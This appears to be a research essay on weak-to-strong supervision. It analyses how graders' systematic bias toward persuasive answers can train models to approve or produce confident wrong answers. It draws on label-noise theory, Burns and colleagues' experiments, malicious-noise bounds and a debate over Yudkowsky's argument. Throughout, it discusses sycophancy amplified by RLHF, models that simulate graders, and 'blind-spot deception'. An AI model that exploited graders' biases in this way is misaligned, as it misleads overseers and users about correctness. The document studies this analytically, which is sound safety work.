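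Collecting more labels can correct random errors only if graders are right more than half the time on each kind of item. An average above one half isn't enough, as Angluin and Laird show with two kinds of item that are both truly positive. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the second makes up the other 90% and has 48% wrong. The true rule disagrees with the 49.2% of all labels that are wrong, but the false rule that only the second kind is positive disagrees with 47.2%, so more data would make a learner more certain of the false rule. Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that, without further assumptions, no amount of noisy data removes the error on items whose most likely noisy label is wrong.

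Human graders are probably right less than half the time on some kinds of answer. Wen and colleagues' graders approved 65.1% of the wrong answers that one trained model gave to reading questions. That figure is an average, and graders may have easily recognized some of the answers as wrong. But if each grader has a 65% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, a majority of 270 graders will almost certainly approve it.

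Graders' mistakes also need to be independent. If their errors on the same answer have a correlation of just 0.01, any number of graders is worth at most 100 independent ones, fewer than the 270 needed at 55% accuracy.

Wu and Sahai's theorem also assumes that the teacher learns from the same kinds of items that it later labels. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found that when a minority group makes up a different share of the teacher's training items than of the items it labels, the student can fail to improve on its teacher even with unlimited weak labels. Human graders may face a similar mismatch if they learned to judge confidence and fluency in people and now apply those habits to language models.

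The student must also represent the truth more prominently than whatever explains the graders' mistakes. This is plausible for a task the student already does well, such as recognising working code, but much less certain for a question at the limit of its ability. A developer may not be able to tell which case applies from the weak labels alone. Li and Cai constructed two situations with identical unlabelled data and weak labels, but a developer should trust a different supervisor in each.

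These theorems concern students that classify a fixed supply of items, which is closer to training a reward model than to the rest of RLHF. A model that writes its own answers can produce more of the kind that graders misjudge. The theory of adversarial noise offers a comparison, though it describes a worst case. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), learners can overcome random flips at any fixed rate below one half, but when an adversary chooses the errors, the learner's error rate essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

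## Why errors that follow persuasiveness do more harm at the same accuracy

Labels that are 55% accurate can produce a perfect student or one that does no better than guessing, depending on which answers the grader gets wrong. A model with two features is enough to show this and to calculate how much bias it takes.

Suppose every answer is either correct or wrong and either persuasive or plain, and all four combinations are equally common. Let t be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let p be +1 for a persuasive answer and −1 for a plain one. A grader approves an answer with probability

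½ + a × t + b × p

Here a is the grader's sensitivity to correctness and b is their sensitivity to persuasiveness. Both are at least zero, and their sum is at most ½ because a probability can't exceed 1.

The grader's accuracy doesn't depend on b, their bias toward persuasive answers. They approve a correct answer with probability ½ + a + b if it is persuasive and ½ + a − b if it is plain, which averages to ½ + a. They reject a wrong answer with probability ½ + a − b if it is persuasive and ½ + a + b if it is plain, which gives the same average.

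With a = 0.05, an unbiased grader (b = 0) and a biased one (b = 0.40) are both right 55% of the time. Each trains a student that can recognise both features and has enough labels to learn the grader's more likely verdict on each kind of answer.

| | Unbiased grader (b = 0) | Biased grader (b = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves correct, persuasive answers | 55% | 95% |
| Approves correct, plain answers | 55% | 15% |
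| Approves wrong, persuasive answers | 45% | 85% |
| Approves wrong, plain answers | 45% | 5% |
| Grader's accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Student's accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The unbiased grader's student learns to approve correct answers and reject wrong ones, for a PGR of 1. The biased grader's student learns to approve whatever is persuasive. It is right half the time, which is worse than its supervisor and gives a PGR of −0.11. Among persuasive answers, the biased grader still favors correct ones slightly, approving 95% of them and 85% of wrong ones. The student doesn't learn this difference, because "approve" is the more likely verdict in both cases.

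### How much bias it takes

The two students disagree only about answers that are correct but plain or wrong but persuasive. On these conflicting answers, the grader is right with probability ½ + a − b. If b is smaller than a, most of these labels are right and the student reaches 100% accuracy. If b is larger than a, most are wrong and the student falls to 50%. If b equals a, the labels are right half the time and the student averages 75%. The grader's overall accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a developer who monitored only that would not notice the student's drop.

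In this model, the switch can happen only if the grader is less than 75% accurate. Since a + b can't exceed ½, b can be larger than a only when a is below ¼. More intuitively, conflicting answers make up half the total, and the grader must misjudge more than half of them to mislead the student about them, which takes mistakes on more than a quarter of all answers.

The closer a grader's accuracy is to chance, the less bias the switch requires. The table reports bias as 2b, the gap between the grader's approval rates for persuasive and plain answers that are equally correct.

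| Grader's accuracy | Student fails if the gap exceeds | Largest gap possible |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 98 points |
| 55% | 10 points | 90 points |
| 60% | 20 points | 80 points |
| 70% | 40 points | 60 points |
| 75% | 50 points | 50 points |

A gap of 10 points is modest. When Park and colleagues changed a few words to make a model's reasoning sound confident instead of hedged, people reported errors 9.9 points less often. The participants were looking for faults in reasoning, not grading answers, so the comparison is rough. But a bias of about that size would put a grader who is 55% accurate at the threshold, while a grader who is 70% accurate would reach it only with a bias four times as large.

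Below the threshold, a student with enough labels can still overcome the grader's systematic errors, but bias increases the number of labels it needs. With b = 0.04, the grader misjudges 49% of conflicting answers and 41% of the others. Diochnos describes this as Massart noise, in which the error rate varies from item to item but stays below one half for every item. Bias has reduced the grader's lead over chance on conflicting answers from five percentage points to one, so the student needs about 25 times as many labels to learn the right verdict on them.

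### Why more labels can make the student worse

Above the threshold, extra labels only make it more certain that the model will learn the wrong lesson. Suppose several graders vote on each answer, and their votes are independent given its correctness and persuasiveness.

| Votes on each answer | Accuracy of the majority, unbiased graders | Accuracy of the majority, biased graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
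| 9 | 62% | 50.3% |
| About 270 | 95% | 50% |

A majority vote of nine biased graders is less accurate on wrong persuasive answers than a single biased grader. The single grader approves 85% of these answers, while the majority approves 99.4%.

The biased graders also look more reliable. Two of them agree on 82.5% of answers, while two unbiased graders agree on only 50.5%, barely more than chance. Developers often treat agreement between graders as a sign of good labels, so here they would choose the graders whose labels make the student fail. The student's fit to its training labels is just as misleading, since the failed student agrees with 90% of them and the perfect student agrees with only 55%.

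A bias only just above the threshold is harder to notice, because the student improves before it gets worse. When b is 0.06 and the student has about 100 labels for each of the four kinds of answer, its accuracy averages 70%. It has almost certainly learned the right verdict where correctness and persuasiveness agree, but it is still close to guessing where they conflict. With 10,000 labels for each kind, it has usually learned the wrong verdict on the conflicting answers, because 51% of their labels are wrong, and its average accuracy falls to 51%. This resembles the weak imitation that Wu and Sahai expect.

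### Why labels cannot reveal which feature is the truth

A cleverer training method can't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a student notices two features of each answer, F and G, and its labels follow the formula

probability of approval = ½ + 0.05 × F + 0.40 × G

If F is correctness and G is persuasiveness, these labels come from the biased grader, who is 55% accurate. If G is correctness and F is persuasiveness, they come from an excellent grader who is 90% accurate and has a slight weakness for style. The answers and labels are the same in both cases, so a student that learns only from them must treat both cases alike. If the student follows G, it is right every time with the excellent grader and half the time with the biased one, and if it follows F, these results are reversed.

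This is an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation and collecting more of the same data will not rule any of them out. Choosing between them requires something besides these labels, such as a few clean labels on answers where F and G differ, or a good reason to believe that the grader is accurate.

Li and Cai prove a general version. Let f be the truth and let a supervisor's labels be g = f + e, where e is the supervisor's error. Now add any function h to the truth and subtract it from the error:

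g = f + e = (f + h) + (e − h)

The labels haven't changed, so they fit a truth of f + h as well as they fit f. Using several supervisors helps only in part. Their disagreements show how their errors differ, but an error they all share cancels out when their labels are compared. For example, if all the supervisors favor confident prose, comparing their labels can't expose that bias.

Li and Cai describe two situations that are indistinguishable without clean labels. A student trained on a particular supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 points lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 point higher in the other. Any method for predicting without clean labels whether training will help is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

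### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai also derive how much of a supervisor's error reaches the student. They assume that the student fits the labels as closely as its internal features allow, measured by squared error, and that it combines those features linearly. Any function of the items then splits into a part the student can represent and a part it can't, and the two parts are uncorrelated in the sense that their squared sizes add up. Write P for the representable part of a function and Q for the rest, and let ‖ ‖² stand for the average square over all items. Then:

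supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

A student trained on g learns Pg, which equals Pf + Pe. It differs from the truth by Pe − Qf, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of those two terms. The student keeps Pe, the errors it can represent, and filters out Qe, the errors it can't. It also misses Qf, the part of the truth it can't represent, but it would miss that even with perfect labels. The student improves on the supervisor only if Qe is larger than Qf.

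This explains how supervisors with the same average error of 5 could produce students with errors of 3 and 6 in Li and Cai's example. Each supervisor's error has a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student adds an error of 2 because it misses part of the truth. A student that filters out the larger part and inherits the smaller has an error of 1 + 2 = 3, while one that does the reverse has an error of 4 + 2 = 6. Given enough room for the supervisor's error to lie in either the part the student filters out or the part it inherits, a supervisor error of 5 can produce any student error from 2 to 7.

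The two-feature model works the same way. Record approval as +1 and rejection as −1. Once the random variation has averaged out, the biased grader's labels are

0.1 × t + 0.8 × p

A student that can represent correctness but not persuasiveness filters out the second term and learns 0.1 × t. This is a poor estimate of t by squared error because it is far too small, but its sign is always right, so the student classifies every answer correctly. A student that can represent both features learns the whole expression, whose sign follows p, so it fails despite its richer representation.

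Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reach a compatible result without assuming a linear student. They relate the student's improvement to its misfit, the average difference between its predictions and the teacher's:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The remainder ε disappears if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. With squared error, the misfit is then the variation between those teachers, and the student gains by averaging it out. A bias that all the teachers share is part of the average, so the student keeps it.

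It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. In Li and Cai's simulation, supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when errors were spread evenly in every direction, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. All their experiments used synthetic data, and they leave to future work the question of whether real supervisors behave this way. Fine-tuning a whole language model can also be treated as linear only as an approximation.

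### Why a strong model would recognise persuasiveness

Language models can probably represent persuasiveness, and a model that couldn't would filter out the grader's bias. Models learn to predict human writing, and a writer's confidence, hesitancy, politeness or flattery affects which words come next. Current models can also write in an assertive or cautious style on request, as Hosking and colleagues' experiment required, and they could hardly do so without some internal representation of the difference.

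Persuasiveness may even be easier to represent than correctness. Whether an answer sounds confident is usually clear from its wording, but checking whether it is correct may require solving the problem, which the student may not be able to do on the hardest questions.

Stronger models may be less vulnerable, however. Liu and colleagues use the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels, when cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, a weak teacher's representation heavily entangles the animal with its background. A strong student partly separates them and needs fewer dimensions to represent the background, which makes it more robust to misleading backgrounds. The student also gains more from training when it represents the background differently from its teacher.

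That last condition is discouraging for human grading, because a language model learned what persuasive writing looks like from people and may well represent persuasiveness much as its graders do. Liu and colleagues' teacher also differs from a biased grader. Its mistakes come from learning from a limited sample with noisy labels, while a biased grader's come from a settled preference. And separating two features doesn't determine which one a student will follow. The student in the two-feature model can learn to ignore correctness because it separates correctness from persuasiveness perfectly.

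### When training can move answers towards the errors

So far the answers have stayed the same while the student learned to classify them, but in RLHF the language model writes them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common if it is positively correlated with that multiplier among the model's original answers, and less common if the correlation is negative. When β is small, the change is approximately

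β × covariance between the trait and the reward

Suppose the reward is the biased grader's probability of approval, and the model starts by writing all four kinds of answer equally often. Reward then has covariance a with correctness and b with persuasiveness. Since b is eight times a, light training increases persuasiveness eight times as fast as correctness. With stronger training (β = 5), the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 62%, while the share of persuasive ones rises from 50% to 98%. As a result, the grader's false positive rate rises from 45% to 84%.

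Shapira and colleagues studied one trait, agreement with a user's false belief. They found that reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and that this preference predicted whether training would make a model more sycophantic.

Error is adversarially correlated when it depends on something the model can change, such as how confident its answers sound, and the change earns approval. Not all systematic error can be exploited this way. For example, a grader might misjudge most answers about contract law. A student could learn those mistakes, but training wouldn't make them more frequent, because users decide how many questions they ask about contract law.

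Learning theory has a worst case for errors that an opponent can aim. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner whose examples are normally accurate but sometimes, with a fixed probability, come from an adversary. The adversary knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and can supply any item with any label. Kearns and Li proved that a learner who wants an error rate below ε can succeed only if the adversary's share of the examples is less than

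ε / (1 + ε)

A learner can get its error rate below 10% only if an adversary controls less than about 9.1% of the examples, regardless of the algorithm or the amount of data. Random label flips at a rate of 45%, by contrast, only increase the number of labels the learner needs.

Diochnos gives a simple version of the proof, which can be illustrated with 1,100 examples. Two candidate rules agree on a common kind of item and disagree on a rare kind that makes up 10% of genuine items. The 1,000 genuine examples include 900 common items and 100 rare ones with the right label. The adversary supplies the other 100 examples, all of them rare items with the wrong label. The learner now has 100 rare items labelled one way and 100 labelled the other, and would see the same split whichever rule was true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 10%. The adversary has deliberately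 created the identification problem described earlier.

The limit is reasonably tight. Kearns and Li show that if the adversary's share is below ε/4, a learner with enough examples can succeed by choosing the rule that fits them best. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, also describes the tolerable rate as proportional to ε.

An adversary who can't choose which items to corrupt is much less dangerous. Diochnos reports a theorem by Sloan about an adversary who may change labels only on items picked at random. Learning from these labels is no harder than learning from random flips at the same rate, because the adversary's only alternative to flipping a label is to leave it correct, which never improves a bad rule's fit relative to the true rule's.

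An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip few of them, and doesn't have to alter any items. In an example that Diochnos gives, the attacker forces a 10% error rate by picking groups of items that together make up about 10% of the data and flipping just over half the labels in each group, which amounts to slightly more than 5% of all labels.

The same reasoning shows that the 75% limit comes from the two-feature model and is not a safe level of accuracy for real graders. In that model, the grader's extra mistakes fall equally on correct plain answers and wrong persuasive ones. If a grader instead misjudged 51% of wrong persuasive answers and nothing else, they would be about 87% accurate, but with enough labels their student would still learn to approve every wrong persuasive answer.

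Malicious noise is only an analogy for RLHF. The language model is weaker than Kearns and Li's adversary in that it doesn't set the labels and may not know which answers are correct. But the adversary controls only a small share of the examples, whereas the model can write every answer its graders see. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much grading error RLHF can tolerate, and a figure measured on the model's answers before training may not help much either.

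### What the two-feature model leaves out

Correctness and persuasiveness are independent in the model, but in practice they may be correlated. If their correlation is c, a share (1 + c)/2 of persuasive answers are correct. The grader's accuracy is then ½ + a + bc, and the accuracy of a student that follows persuasiveness is ½ + c/2. If 60% of persuasive answers are correct (c = 0.2), the biased grader is 63% accurate and the student 60%. If more than 75% of persuasive answers are correct, the student is more accurate than the grader.

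The swayed grader, who ignored correctness, is a similar case. A student that approved an answer whenever it was persuasive would judge about 60 of the 100 answers correctly, five more than the grader. The erratic grader was just as accurate as the swayed one, but could train a student to judge all 100 correctly, given enough labels.

A student that learns probabilities instead of verdicts keeps some of the biased grader's information about correctness. It scores correct persuasive answers at 95% and wrong persuasive ones at 85%, so it ranks the correct ones higher. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it picks the correct one 75% of the time, failing only when the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is persuasive. Reward models also assign scores, and the highest score goes to answers that are both correct and persuasive, so training still rewards a language model for being correct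 when it can do so easily. But correctness adds only 10 points to the score, compared with 80 for persuasiveness.

The choice of loss affects how much of this information the student learns. Xu and colleagues found that students benefit from making more decisive predictions than their teachers, and that reversing the usual cross-entropy loss makes training less sensitive to a teacher's uncertainty. Decisiveness helps when the labels favour the correct verdict, since it turns the unbiased grader's 55% into a confident, correct verdict. With the biased grader, it turns both 95% and 85% into confident approval and removes the difference between them.

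The model also assumes that training continues until the student has learned everything in the labels. A linear student trained by gradient descent learns features with larger variance sooner. Early in training, each feature's contribution to the student's predictions is proportional to the feature's variance multiplied by its influence on the labels. Persuasiveness has eight times as much influence as correctness on the biased grader's labels, so the student will follow correctness at first only if correctness has more than eight times the variance. In that case, stopping while the student still follows correctness would give 100% accuracy, and continuing would lower it to 50%. A developer without clean labels would have trouble knowing when to stop.

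Finally, a real student has prior knowledge. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the change in a trait depends on p(1 − p), where p is now the share of the model's original answers that have the trait. This product is 0.25 if a model endorses a user's false belief half the time, but only about 0.01 if it does so 1% of the time. In the second case, light training with the same difference in reward has about a twenty-fifth of the effect. A grader's bias should therefore do the most damage on questions where the model is unsure, which are often hard for graders too.

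*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how prior knowledge affects a student that learns from a biased supervisor. In its theory, a model that starts from random settings learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pre-training can place the model close enough to the truth for training to pull it closer, though the supervisor's bias may pull it elsewhere. If μ measures the strength of the pull towards the truth and φ is an upper limit on the size of the bias, training is guaranteed to bring the student closer only while its distance from the truth is greater than φ/μ. The student's progress then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias, and a student that is already closer to the truth than that has no guarantee of gaining anything from the labels. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of partly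 trained versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, and found that students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pre-training.

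## Whether a strong student copies the grader's errors

In the two-feature model, a student with enough labels copies the grader's more common verdict on every kind of answer, including the mistaken verdicts. Real language models train on limited data and already have a great deal of knowledge, so they may copy less. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, which newer systems have since overtaken. They kept label accuracy fixed and varied only which items were mislabeled.

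### Errors the student can predict

The simplest test used SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a medium-sized language model, recorded its internal features and trained linear classifiers on them. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use them all and so could reproduce the supervisor's verdicts exactly. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 questions with gold labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

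The students barely improved on their supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared many of the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues then made a second set of labels by flipping gold labels at random until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

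They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the verdicts of a supervisor with 300 features. Students trained on the resulting verdicts came close to the supervisor's original accuracy, averaging out the random errors but keeping most of the predictable ones.

A student that copies its supervisor's systematic errors can still look successful. Suppose a supervisor's rule is right 80% of the time, random flips reverse 20% of its verdicts, and the student would reach 90% accuracy with gold labels. The supervisor's labels are then 68% accurate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student that learns the rule exactly, including its mistakes, is 80% accurate, so it recovers about 55% of the gap between 68% and 90% (a PGR of 0.55) without correcting any systematic errors.

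Burns and colleagues next fine-tuned whole language models. For each task, they started with gold labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in several ways:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts, or on the shortest;
- on the items where a strong model trained on gold labels was least confident;
- on the items which that model got right most confidently.

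The students' PGR varied widely between these patterns of error, even though the labels were equally accurate. When the errors were random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were a weak model's own mistakes, students often improved at first and then began to reproduce the mistakes. Students began reproducing the errors much sooner when they fell on the longest prompts.

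These patterns are probably more extreme than a human grader's errors. If the error rate is 40%, flipping the labels on the longest prompts makes every label wrong for the longest 40% and right for the rest. A grader who is merely less accurate on long prompts would still give the student some correct labels on them.

In the last test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's answer and asked for the student's. The student could then match its training labels by copying that answer. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

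In a repeat of the test, adding a confidence loss, which pulls the student towards its own current verdicts as well as the weak labels, raised average PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks. With the verdict in the prompt, average PGR reached only 0.046, although results varied and the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

This test varied how easily the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes while keeping the mistakes themselves the same. That makes the comparison clean but artificial, because a model that learns from people has to predict their verdict from the answer instead of reading it in the prompt. The test approximates a student that can make this prediction almost perfectly.

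### Why larger students copied fewer mistakes

Larger students trained on ordinary labels from a weak model repeated that model's mistakes less often than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger students were also trained to match the labels and had more capacity to do so. On chess puzzles and chat preferences, larger students also agreed with the weak model less overall. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pre-trained model to learn, at least from limited data.

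Some of the decline may occur simply because large models get more hard questions right. Two small models will often get the same hard questions wrong even if both learn from gold labels. Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 two-option questions wrong and its student repeats 28 of those mistakes. If the same student would have made 15 of the 28 after training on gold labels, copying accounts for at most 13. Researchers will therefore overstate copying unless they also measure how often a student trained on gold labels makes the supervisor's mistakes.

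The training curves are better evidence that students copied their supervisors' errors. On chat preferences, students much larger than their supervisors often improved and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language tasks, though Burns and colleagues could identify that point only with gold labels. With the confidence loss, stopping early raised PGR on language tasks by only about 5 points, which suggests that the loss had already prevented much of the copying.

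More labels can have the same effect as longer training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear models trained until they fit their labels fully. When teacher and student have the same features, the student outperforms the teacher only if the number of weak labels lies within an intermediate range. Below that range the student has too little to learn from, and above it the student inherits the teacher's noise. When the student has more features than the teacher, the upper limit still applies in some cases, but in others the student outperforms the teacher once it has enough features.

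The trend with size could reverse if the supervisor is a person. Language models learn from human writing, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, so larger students may copy more of a grader's mistakes.

The chat-preference results can't show whether a strong student copies the grader's errors, because the gold labels in that task were human choices, including any mistaken ones. If the graders preferred flattering answers, a student that learned to prefer flattery would have counted as more accurate.

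### Newer tests and their error rates

More recent studies use more realistic errors or training methods, but their comparisons don't hold the error rate fixed.

Liu and colleagues tested their theory of misleading backgrounds with ten pairs of teachers and students on several image collections, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird. The student's advantage over its teacher tended to shrink as the share of unusual images became more different between the teacher's training data and the images it labelled. This is good evidence that a teacher's reliance on backgrounds can limit its student. But changing the share of unusual images can also change how many labels are wrong. They would have needed a student trained on random errors at the same rate to isolate the effect of the pattern of errors.

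They then retrained each student on the items where it was most confident. This consistently improved its accuracy and didn't require anyone to mark which images were unusual. The method presumably works only if the student's confident verdicts are more accurate than its others, which would not be the case if it was confident because an answer sounded right.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied the mistakes students make when their supervisors are unsure. They trained a weak model on human preferences, used it to relabel other preference data and trained a strong model on the new labels. They tried four combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their main measure is the share of the strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is close to undecided. They call this blind-spot deception, although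 the measure doesn't test for intent to deceive.

The weak model had no strong preference in these cases, so the student can't simply have copied a confident mistake. It may be turning a slight preference in the labels into a strong one, as the student in the two-feature model does. Osooli and colleagues found that such errors were most strongly associated with the strong model's variance, a measure of how much its estimates differ between answers, and less strongly with how closely the two models' estimates moved together.

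The study is correlational and doesn't compare patterned and random errors at equal rates. Its main measure can also rise when a model improves. If a student makes 20 errors, five of them in blind spots, and training removes ten of the others, the share in blind spots rises from 25% to 50% with no new mistakes. Human choices also serve as the gold labels, as in the chat-preference task, so the measure can't detect errors the student has learned from people.

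The study closest to comparing random with systematic human error is by Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They trained a small model to combine the scores of ten AI judges into a prediction of how a person would rate an answer from 0 to 10. Large language models told to play 14 different characters, such as a professor or a child, supplied the "human" ratings. The researchers then corrupted a growing share of the training ratings in one of three ways:

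- random noise of about three points in either direction;
- a consistent shift of up to two points up or down;
- compression of the scale, so that ratings ran from 2 to 8.

Without corruption, the model explained about 58% of the variation in ratings. It still explained more than 50% when 30% of the ratings had random noise, but less than 40% when half had systematic changes. Of the systematic changes, compression lowered the figure most.

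Compression moves a rating by at most two points, so smaller systematic errors seem to have done more harm than larger random ones. This is partly because the measure penalises predictions that are too high or too low even if they put the answers in the right order. Neither compression nor a uniform shift changes the order of one rater's scores, so a grader comparing two answers would make the same choice with or without these errors. The errors also depended on who gave the rating, not on whether the answer sounded confident, so the experiment did not test persuasion-correlated error.

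*Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on choosing which weak labels to use, cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student completely when the data change between training and use. This evidence again combines label errors with unfamiliar data, so it does not isolate the effect of the error pattern. Burns and colleagues' tests therefore remain the best evidence here that the pattern matters when accuracy is equal, although none of their error patterns came from human graders.

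### Twenty noisy labels for every clean one

People who expect students to overcome human error often cite a much older result. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on images whose labels were mostly wrong. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network was still 91% accurate on correctly labelled test images after training on 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one.

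*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between Simplicia, who is fairly hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. Simplicia cites the result that networks can learn digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased human ratings would be catastrophic rather than just make a model slightly worse.

Doomimir's argument resembles one that Eliezer Yudkowsky makes in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forum discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes him as saying that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings must therefore include those errors. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings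 would kill the people who gave them.

Simplicia's evidence depends on the label noise being random. A random label is sometimes right by chance, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other nine digits, so the correct label remains the most common one.

| Random labels for each clean label | Share of labels that are correct | Share that name any particular wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
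| 20 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% |

Rolnick and colleagues' results also fit the theory of random errors. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total number of labels needed rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23-fold. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.0, for which the inverse-square rule predicts a rise of about 21-fold.

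They also tested systematic noise. With twenty noisy labels for each clean one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, including digits that networks often confuse with the correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct label. In an exact tie, the labels favor neither digit, so a network should be right only about half the time. The researchers stopped at the tie and never made a wrong label the most common.

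The noise also depended only on which digit an image showed. A smudged 7 was no more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one, so no kind of image had mostly wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that mistakes come from an unknown random process, not an adversary.

The result therefore supports both sides. Networks can tolerate a lot of error, both random and systematic, as long as the correct label is the most common one. Simplicia's argument includes this condition, so the two sides disagree about whether human graders meet it. Wen and colleagues' graders didn't meet it on the reading task, where they approved most of the trained models' wrong answers.

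If the labels train a reward model, the grader's bias can persist even when the student's verdicts are all correct, because a reward model learns scores as well as verdicts. For example, a grader in the two-feature model might be slightly less sensitive to persuasiveness (b = 0.04) than to correctness (a = 0.05). A student trained on enough of this grader's labels classifies every answer correctly, but it learns approval rates of 59% for correct persuasive answers, 51% for correct plain ones, 49% for wrong persuasive ones and 41% for wrong plain ones. Training against these scores still rewards persuasiveness almost as strongly as correctness.

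In this example, even if every wrong answer became persuasive, the grader's false positive rate would rise only from 45% to 49%, and a correct answer would still score higher than a wrong one. Simplicia expects a modest loss, which is reasonable in this range but much less so if the language model can find answers more persuasive than any in the training data, or if b exceeds a.

Neither outcome would establish Yudkowsky's larger claim. He describes what would follow from learning and maximising ratings perfectly, and real training does neither. Simplicia argues that what happens when training falls short of that depends on how deep learning works in practice. But *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody is on course to solve its difficulties in time, on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, even though it doesn't present them as impossible to solve. Experiments on digits can't show whether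 developers will get the warning they need.

### Learning the truth or learning the grader

A more general reason for optimism is that a model may learn the truth more easily than a grader's mixture of truth and error. Burns and colleagues make a version of this argument, suggesting that weak labels need only draw out what a strong model already represents. In one experiment, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned visual features without human labels and had never been taught the categories. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with gold labels, which gives a PGR of about 0.42.

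Simplicia gives two other examples. Networks trained on some sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, can learn a method that works on sums they haven't seen. Two programs that represent words as lists of numbers can look completely different and still encode nearly the same relationships between words. Doomimir replies that arithmetic has a single consistent solution and that messier tasks won't have one.

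Human grading poses a problem because the grader's verdict may also be a natural concept. Burns and colleagues discuss a possible failure that Christiano and colleagues described in 2022, in which a model becomes a "human simulator" and learns to say what a person would conclude, even when it has information that points to a different answer.

Training on human verdicts can favour a student that copies the grader's errors. A student that reports the truth and one that predicts the grader's verdict agree wherever the grader is right, but only the second matches the labels where the grader is predictably wrong. A truthful student would therefore fit a biased grader's labels much less closely than one that judged by persuasiveness.

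Training can still produce the truthful student if it stops early, or if the model represents correctness much more prominently than persuasiveness, which Wu and Sahai's theorem also requires. Predicting a grader may also require the model to learn more, since it must represent a person's mistakes as well as the subject. But a language model has already learned much of this by predicting human writing.

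*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* gives an example of how little it can take to steer a model towards the intended concept. A program learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to teach it to go to the coin.

This is the same identification problem as the one with correctness and persuasiveness. In the game, a few informative cases solved it, but the rewards there were always accurate, and a biased grader misjudges most of the informative cases.

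Even a student that copies its supervisor's verdicts may keep a good internal representation of the truth. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on gold labels for a group of language tasks. Accuracy was 72% with the features of the untouched model and 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, not far below the 82% they got by fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels. They cite a similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which models trained on biased data gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. Copying a grader's errors may therefore be reversible, provided somebody has enough reliable labels to identify the truth in the model's internal representation.

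### Whether a student could discount flattery

A sufficiently capable student might recognise a grader's weaknesses and allow for them. For example, if it detected that a grader preferred an answer mainly because it was flattering, it might treat that choice as a mistake and give it less weight. A language model could learn from the many warnings about flattery in human writing that people think it distorts judgement and doesn't make an answer better.

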